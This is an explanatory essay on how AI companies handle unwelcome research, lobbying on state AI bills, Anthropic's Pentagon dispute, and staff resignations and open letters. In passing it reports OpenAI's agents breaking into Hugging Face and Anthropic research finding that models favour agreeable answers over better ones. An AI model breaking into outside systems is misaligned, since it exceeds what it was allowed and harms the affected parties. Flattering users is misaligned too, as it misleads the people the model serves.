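In December 2025 WIRED reported that this team was in conflict with the company. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, four sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing evidence that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two employees had quit over it. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes him as calling the team a "de facto advocacy arm" in his farewell message. TechBriefly worded the phrase differently, and OpenAI has not published the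 message. DigiconAsia reports that WIRED's sources also said OpenAI had cut back on studies like its 2023 paper on which jobs are most exposed to AI. Under Chatterji, the team did publish a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo after Cunningham left that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them", but that OpenAI should also "build solutions", given its leading role in deploying AI. Building solutions is a sensible goal for a company, but requiring them before publication would hold back papers on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, where outside help would be most useful.

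Further accusations followed from the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for The New York Times. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises what her anonymous sources said about Lehane. They claimed he had killed or sidelined five research projects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gender gap in the use of ChatGPT
- differences in its use between cities and the countryside
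- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That could explain dropping the long-run forecasts, but not dropping a count of how many women use ChatGPT, which is clearly applied research. Saunders thinks Sun's reporting suggests that OpenAI made forecasts and then chose not to publish them, but "killed or sidelined" could equally describe studies that nobody finished. Managers often drop unfinished projects. Blocking a finished paper is more serious because the company is keeping something it knows from the public.

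OpenAI still publishes research on work and jobs. One of its economists presented labour market research in April 2026 (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026). Its GDPval test measures how well models perform 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts it among the evidence supporting people who are alarmed about white-collar jobs. But a high GDPval score also advertises the model to employers, so publishing the test shows less about OpenAI's openness than publishing a forecast of layoffs would.

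Universities cannot easily fill the gap, because the companies have better data on how people use their products and can pay economists far more. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, has said he hopes the companies are not hiring economists just to promote their views.

### What companies and universities study

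A handful of disputes cannot show how common such decisions are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those from six American universities. The 9,439 papers came from a search of OpenAlex, a research database, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

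The researchers then picked out papers on safety and reliability. They searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", which kept about half the papers, and used a language model to filter out about two-thirds of those. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. They used an OpenAI model to sort the papers into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. To avoid counting shared papers twice, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

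Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while ethics and bias were far more prominent in university research. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for eight areas in which AI products already pose serious risks. These areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows the researchers' counts after dividing the credit, and the ratio calculated from those counts.

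| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers for each company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
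| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies trail universities most in research on misinformation and medicine. But as a share of total output, they publish twice as much as universities on false answers and coding errors. These errors are embarrassing, but customers complain about them, so research that reduces them pays for itself. This pattern looks more like companies choosing commercially useful topics than a general ban on bad news.

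A difference in topics doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a paper. If a company published four papers on persuasion, its researchers may have written only those four, or they may have written twelve and lost eight in review, and a count of published papers can't distinguish the two cases. Universities also have hospitals and medical schools, which would lead them to study medicine more. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with catastrophic risks, both of which can shape a research programme before anyone writes a draft.

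The study probably also undercounts what companies disclose. It leaves out system cards (the reports companies publish about new models), some of which discuss persuasion.

The figures on Google DeepMind are more suggestive, because its output of papers fell more steeply between 2023 and 2024 than any other institution's except Meta's, for which the data are incomplete. Strauss and colleagues think competition and the laboratory's new responsibility for Gemini may explain the fall, which fits what DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times. But output also fell noticeably at Microsoft and three of the universities, so company secrecy is probably not the whole explanation.

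### Bad news that companies do publish

Companies sometimes publish findings that make their own models look bad. Anthropic's researchers have shown that language models tend to favour agreeable answers over better ones. In January 2026 the company released research on people who let its model Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. One of them told Claude, "You made me do stupid things." Saunders also describes an Anthropic experiment in which junior engineers used its coding tool. The tool did not make them much faster, and they understood the work less well when quizzed. That result could reduce Anthropic's sales, since programmers are among its main customers.

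These papers are strong evidence that Anthropic does not block everything unflattering. They are weaker evidence that it publishes whatever it finds, because, as Saunders argues, publishing bad results is part of its brand. An internal employee survey became public in April 2026 only through a leak.

Outside researchers who need a company's cooperation can face publication review too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR test internal models and see unpublished evidence so that it could write a report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies. Each company could decide which of that evidence METR could publish. After a later pilot at OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

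### When security is a good reason

Security justifies withholding details that would help an attacker before anyone could respond, such as an unfixed way around a model's safeguards or the steps for making a pathogen. Even then, researchers can usually disclose that the danger exists. Security is a poor reason to hide evidence that a product works badly.

A model's design is a harder case, because it is a trade secret that also affects safety. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it had suspected of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had warned colleagues that some possible new designs could make models harder to understand or control. A leaked design could help a careless rival, but the public has a strong interest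 in knowing whether people can still monitor these systems.

OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" and denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company also pointed to its published research on monitoring models. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and say they never received a written explanation of which information they had allegedly mishandled. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting security, a trade secret or its reputation.

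Anthropic set its limits in advance when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. A list like this can be too broad, but setting it in advance makes it harder for a company to invent an objection after seeing an unwelcome result.

A useful record of publication review would give the date of each draft, the ground for any objection, the department that raised it, the changes it wanted and the date of the next review. It could omit reviewers' names so that they could speak freely, and an author in Gebru's position would still know what she had to answer. An outside reader who had promised confidentiality could then compare a sample of blocked drafts with published papers. Reviewers acting on security concerns would mostly cut methods and leave conclusions alone, and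 they would release a paper once engineers had fixed the flaw. If reviewers approved a test's results for publication when the company's model did well but blocked results from the same test when it did badly, they were probably protecting the company's reputation.

Such a record would miss any study that managers stopped before anyone wrote a draft, as may have happened with OpenAI's five projects. Saunders compares OpenAI with drug companies, which for decades left failed clinical trials unpublished until reforms forced them to disclose more. AI companies could register each planned study at the start, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared. Registration would suit a survey of ChatGPT users better than exploratory work, which often changes direction.

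Strauss and colleagues would rather let outsiders do the research. They propose giving academics limited, privacy-protected access to data on how people use AI products, and giving accredited auditors more access. They would also shield companies that share data, and researchers who investigate in good faith, from some lawsuits. An economist outside OpenAI could then measure the gender gap in ChatGPT use without Lehane's permission.

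## Deciding what the company asks of governments

Chris Lehane oversees both OpenAI's economic research and its lobbying, so he has to weigh what the public would learn from a study against how lawmakers might respond to it. Other policy staff face similar conflicts whenever their company takes a position on a law or a government contract.

### Three jobs under one head

A policy researcher can succeed by producing an unwelcome finding, but that finding can be a problem for a lobbyist, who needs a bill to pass, fail or change as the company wanted. Use policies are the rules on what customers may do with a model, and the people who write them have to prevent abuse without driving honest customers away.

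Governments ask AI companies for advice on regulation because the companies know their own models best. Suppose a company's researchers find that a model could help criminals attack a power grid. The researchers may want the law to require testing, but the lobbyists can see that compulsory tests would delay launches and give prosecutors grounds to sue. Lawmakers expect one answer from the company, and if both groups report to the head of lobbying, that person can settle the argument before the chief executive hears of it. If the researchers have a different manager, that manager can at least take their case higher.

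Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, led OpenAI's policy work until Lehane replaced her in August 2024. In May 2023 she sat behind Sam Altman as he proposed to the Senate that companies should need a licence to develop large language models, an idea he has since retreated from. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House, fought housing rules on Airbnb's behalf and set up a political fund for the cryptocurrency industry. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, quotes a former employee who remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" An OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane aimed to make AI's disruption work "to people's benefit" and that the company relies on technical advice in forming its positions.

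Lehane's arrival only partly explains OpenAI's change of tone. By March 2025 the leading AI companies in general had moved from asking for regulation to talking about growth and competition with China (Axios, 2025). Lobbyists at any of these companies would have noticed that the new administration wanted to hear about growth.

In July 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball joined OpenAI to lead a small team that works on catastrophic risk, jobs and relations with governments. He announced the move in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* and said the team would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and work with both technical staff and Lehane's department. This gives researchers a second route to senior leadership that bypasses Lehane, the head of lobbying, but Kwon has also done plenty of advocacy, including signing OpenAI's letter against California's SB 1047.

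### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols, which state agencies would have enforced. An early draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic's head of state policy, Hank Dempsey, wrote to a member of the state assembly on 23 July 2024, offering conditional support for the bill and proposing changes. Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act against a developer before anything had gone wrong. It wanted the law to deter carelessness by holding companies responsible for catastrophes.

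State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, then amended it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. But they gave some of the division's powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain and still disliked the agency's powers over audits.

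These requests suited more than one group at Anthropic. Its safety researchers could reasonably argue that the science was too young for detailed rules, and its lawyers would have wanted a weaker regulator regardless of the state of the science.

OpenAI opposed the amended bill on the same day. In OpenAI's letter (2024), Kwon argued that models which might help people make weapons are a matter of national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to having the state's attorney general and a new state board enforce it. But he proposed no amendments, and his main argument would have applied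 to almost any state law on advanced models.

Two days later, former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) compared the companies. They disagreed with some of Anthropic's changes but credited it with raising specific concerns and then accepting the result. They wrote that OpenAI had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses".

Some current employees also disagreed with OpenAI, and in early September a group of them signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Kwon had sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to. The former employee quoted by Lapowsky said that longtime staff thought the bill was fairly mild, and described the policy team as "just like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported".

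OpenAI says it opposed the bill before Lehane officially took over policy, which makes it hard to blame him for the dispute. Kwon's note reflects well on the company, since many employers would have forbidden staff to contradict them in public. But permission to sign a letter gave the researchers no say in OpenAI's position. Newsom vetoed the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns, so the veto can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

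### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required companies to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks. It also protected whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, while repeating that it would prefer a federal law.

In a letter to Newsom that August, Lehane (2025) suggested an alternative, a "California Approach" that would reinforce safety frameworks from other democracies, and wrote that OpenAI would consider being the first to sign it. In its summary of the letter, OpenAI called consistent federal guidelines the best way to encourage innovation and "level the playing field for start-ups".

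SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had supported the bill, responded, "I laughed out loud." Both men may have been sincere, because a company can think it is improving a bill by asking that it require less. By mid-2026 OpenAI was listing SB 53 among the state laws it supports.

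Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, a similar bill in New York, to match SB 53 closely before signing it in December 2025, and Lehane praised her for harmonising the two. Matching laws are cheaper to follow, and even a safety team might welcome them if they mean less paperwork and more testing.

| | SB 1047, early draft | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Yearly certifications to a new state division | Safety protocols, audits and liability for harm | Published information on catastrophic risks |
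| Anthropic | Would support it if amended | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Held talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed it | Proposed an alternative, and later said it supported the law |
| Outcome | Wiener amended it | Newsom vetoed it | In force since January 2026 |

### Political money and subpoenas

Company leaders can also use their own money to influence legislation without a policy team's approval. In August 2025, backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), with $100 million. It aims to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws and keep politicians who promote them out of office. Lapowsky reports that it raised $125 million in 2025 and that Lehane helped create it. These totals do not show how much of the money came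 from Brockman.

The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a supplier to the immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder had given money to the fund. Bores says he left Palantir because of its work for those authorities. He thought the fund announced its campaign so early "to scare anyone else from taking action". OpenAI referred questions to the fund, which didn't reply.

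OpenAI now says it supports the rewritten RAISE Act, which means that its president, Greg Brockman, has helped pay for a campaign against the main sponsor of a law his company endorses. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. OpenAI stresses that he did so in a personal capacity, but a politician who wants to please OpenAI or avoid offending it is unlikely to care whether the money came from Brockman or the company. Employees who disagree with Brockman can write to a governor, but hardly any of them can match his donations.

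Opponents have set up their own funds. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes the director of one, Guardrails Alliance, who accuses OpenAI of publicly supporting safety measures while privately lobbying against them.

When Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on AI safeguards for children, OpenAI introduced a less extensive competing measure. Common Sense called this a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", but the two later agreed on a joint proposal. OpenAI says that it acted because protecting children was urgent, and that the joint proposal is the strongest measure of its kind in the country. Several other child safety groups have criticised the joint proposal.

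In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed advocacy groups that had opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. One of them, Encode, had filed a brief against the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit. A sheriff's deputy took a subpoena to Calvin's home that sought all documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of the bill. Fortune (2025) quotes a recipient at another group, the Midas Project, who wrote that he would gladly have said Musk did not fund him, but OpenAI wanted a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

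Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation" and noted that Encode had chosen to support Musk in the case. It was fair to ask whether Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was also paying its critics. Calvin denied it, though Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk has donated in the past. But possible funding from Musk is a much weaker reason to demand documents about a state bill or conversations with journalists. OpenAI says that its lawyers, not Lehane, ran the process. If so, the legal department antagonized groups whose trust the policy team would need the next time it supported a safety law.

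### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that refuses a government's terms can lose both a customer and a regulator's goodwill. Lehane told Axios (2026) in May that AI companies need light regulation and government contracts, while the government needs their systems. By then, Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing a government's terms.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. Its use policy excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared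 Anthropic's model Claude a "supply chain risk" on 3 March, and that his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes her finding that the government's actions "constituted unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

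| Question | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes, the law concerns an "adversary" | No, its motive is irrelevant |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for speaking out? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
| Does the designation stand? | No | Yes |

The two designations are separate, although some press reports suggested that the California ruling still shielded Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as fully in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

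The appeals court's reasoning matters for everyone who writes use policies. The majority held that Anthropic was "manipulating" its product when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges noted that Claude had turned down requests from government users, and that a disagreement over an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

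The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the majority's case was weak. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The Pentagon still had a reasonable complaint, because a commander cannot plan around software that may not carry out an order because of limits its supplier chose. But it could have addressed this by buying from another supplier, without forbidding its contractors to use Claude.

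Anthropic kept its use policy and accepted the loss, so the staff who write its rules prevailed over those who handle sales and government relations. The direct loss was small, since the whole contract was worth about 0.6% of the revenue that Moran reports for the first nine months of 2026. The ban on contractors could cost far more, because it may push companies that do defence work to drop Claude. Even so, refusing one of Anthropic's largest customers would be a harder test of whether it keeps to its policy. If the ruling stands, sales staff at any AI company can object that a new limit on military use might put all of its defence business at risk.

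### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". He also endorsed four California bills on independent assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in what models can do. OpenAI had also lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

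All four bills had already passed the legislature when the endorsements came, and Newsom signed two of them that same day, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports. Support would have mattered much more in the spring, when legislators were still arguing over the text.

OpenAI may have become convinced that the danger is real. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Lehane cited a warning by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". He wrote that if safety requires slower progress, safety should come first. A company that cared only about sales would be reluctant to put that in writing, since critics will quote it against the company at the next launch.

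But rules can also protect a large company from smaller rivals. In August OpenAI had proposed expanding California's requirements, and a critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of extra staff, technology and committees would create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Suppose that complying costs any developer $50 million a year. That is 0.4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Lehane's exemption for small developers answers part of this objection, because a start-up far behind OpenAI would pay nothing. But a start-up about to catch up, which is the greatest threat to OpenAI, would still bear the cost.

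Pressure from staff could explain the timing. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a petition asking for ways to slow development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told a company-wide meeting that same week that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other companies. The July petition is a more plausible influence than Coxon's resignation, which can hardly have caused an announcement that appeared a day later with four endorsements. OpenAI had also already asked for stricter state rules in August. It is hard to separate staff pressure from conviction, however, when the chief scientist is among the worried employees.

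OpenAI may also have expected regulation anyway and wanted to help write it. In May, Lehane had warned that "bad politics" could crush AI companies that failed to share the wealth they create.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what OpenAI will do next.

| Situation | Conviction | Advantage over smaller rivals | Pressure from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill puts heavy costs on the largest companies alone | Supports it | Opposes it | Supports it if staff are paying attention |
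| Lobbyists negotiate details in private | Same position as in public | Seeks fixed costs for every developer near the frontier | Weaker position than in public |
| Staff turn to other worries | Keeps its position | Keeps it while it hurts rivals | Lets it fade |

OpenAI's conduct since September gives mixed evidence of real concern. No law required it to let in the four outside evaluators it named in November. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But thezvi judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The concern looks real, with limits on what OpenAI will give up for it, though staff pressure would produce much the same result.

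Lehane also called for shared industry standards on when to slow down or stop, which would probably suit safety teams at every company. But competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation alone can deter them. Felstead quotes a 2024 request by Anthropic for official guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Such guidance would do little to hold back small rivals, so a company that lobbies hard for it is probably not trying to shield itself from competition.

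A bill that a company drafts in private is likely to reveal more about what it wants than its public calls for regulation. Anthropic has supported regulation for longer than OpenAI, yet Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated. Under the bill, the government could stop the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and proved to a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would undo much of SB 53. Anthropic could defend a single national standard because it has always said it preferred one, and courts do need to check a power to halt a company's work. But a power this difficult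 to use would be of little help to a safety researcher who wanted the government to be able to stop a reckless competitor.

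## Resignation, open letters and whistleblowing

Staff who cannot count on a regulator to stop a dangerous project have to act themselves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", which is leaving the organisation, and "voice", which is trying to change it, whether by talking to a manager or petitioning publicly. Loyalty affects how long people keep arguing before they leave.

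### When leaving helps and when it hurts

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries. The railways lost their most persistent critics, and the drop in revenue hardly mattered because public money covered their losses.

When the most worried researchers at an AI company resign, the remaining critics can become more likely to leave too. Imagine ten researchers whose worry about a new model runs from 1 to 10, one at each level. The average is 5.5. If the two most worried resign, the average drops to 4.5, and the person at level 8 now holds the most extreme view on the team. Colleagues will find that person easier to dismiss, which gives them a reason to resign too. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher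 who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a similar pressure, saying that the majority and people's incentives both shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company.

Threatening to leave can also make managers listen. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire them. When hundreds of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman returned, he was back within days.

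Safety researchers usually have less power to pressure a company by resigning than colleagues who train models. Losing an important member of the training team may delay the next model, whereas a researcher who studies how to control future models can leave without affecting current products. Their departure mostly harms the company's reputation, and only if they explain why they left.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

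At least ten people associated with long-term safety work had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Goldman lists Superalignment team leaders Sutskever and Leike, co-founder John Schulman, and seven others. Kokotajlo told her that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

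Kokotajlo was well placed to estimate the loss, since he had worked at OpenAI for about two years and still had friends on the safety staff. But Goldman's article gives neither a list of the 30 people nor a rule for deciding who belonged on it. The rule could change the result, because Kokotajlo said some former members of Superalignment had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could do similar work. If three of the 14 missing people had done that, counting them would reduce the loss from 47% to 37%.

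Goldman also gives no departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, so it is unclear whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast. The estimate does not cover people who worked on the safety of current products, whereas Kolter's 2026 figure of about 200 safety staff does. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence and was not ready for it.

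An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial, but gave no alternative to Kokotajlo's count.

At least four of the ten later worked for rivals. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov were at Anthropic in July 2026, and Schulman was chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Their departures weakened the safety side at OpenAI and strengthened it at other companies. Someone who cares about the whole industry might consider that a fair exchange, but it doesn't help the people still arguing for safety inside OpenAI.

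Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure from OpenAI in May 2024, pointed out that many colleagues were still working on policy, ethics and preparedness. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that she also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI made it very expensive for people to explain why they had left. Under exit papers that Vox obtained that month, leavers could lose their vested equity unless they signed a promise within 60 days never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that they had made the promise. In two cases that Vox examined, the company gave people only seven days to sign. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former staff from tender offers.

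Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it. His public remarks about giving up the money helped expose the agreements, which Vox reported on the same week that Leike resigned.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision that allowed it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but he was still responsible for them.

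OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the ban on criticizing the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. People who left still had to keep confidential information secret.

The threat could deter criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million in equity had to weigh publishing a critical essay against the risk of losing that money, and most people would stay quiet. So the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements also illegally discouraged staff from going to the authorities.

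### Resignations at Google and Anthropic in 2026

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to change a deal Google had signed with the Pentagon before he resigned over it. He thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. He resigned in July, writing that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". Google replied that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments are not binding, which was his reason for leaving. Google's reply, at least as NDTV reports it, does not address that objection.

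Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, complained about the AI race as a whole. He had researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

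Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that its shares begin to vest after six. By leaving early he gave up his shares, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company, as people sometimes do when its staff talk about extinction. He still owns equity in OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, but he criticised both companies.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how one researcher judged the pressure on both companies, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

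Colleagues publicly supported Coxon but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Most companies preparing for a stock market listing would not want their staff to post such statements.

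*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Coxon may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had already asked in June for a coordinated way to pause.

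His post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, warned that "the world is in peril" in a post that drew about a million views in two days. The response surprised Sharma, who writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly.

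Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, as most Americans had turned against new data centres by September. He also describes a cascade in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether a warning is true or false, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is more likely to be right than Sharma. The views did get politicians' attention. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

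### Two open letters

An open letter lets staff speak out together without resigning. In June 2024, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. Of the seven named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at the company he was listed under.

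The signatories argued that with so little government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", in words quoted by The Hill. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which the website AI for Less Suffering summarises:

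- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- a process for reporting concerns in which staff can verify that they stay anonymous
- freedom to raise such concerns with regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

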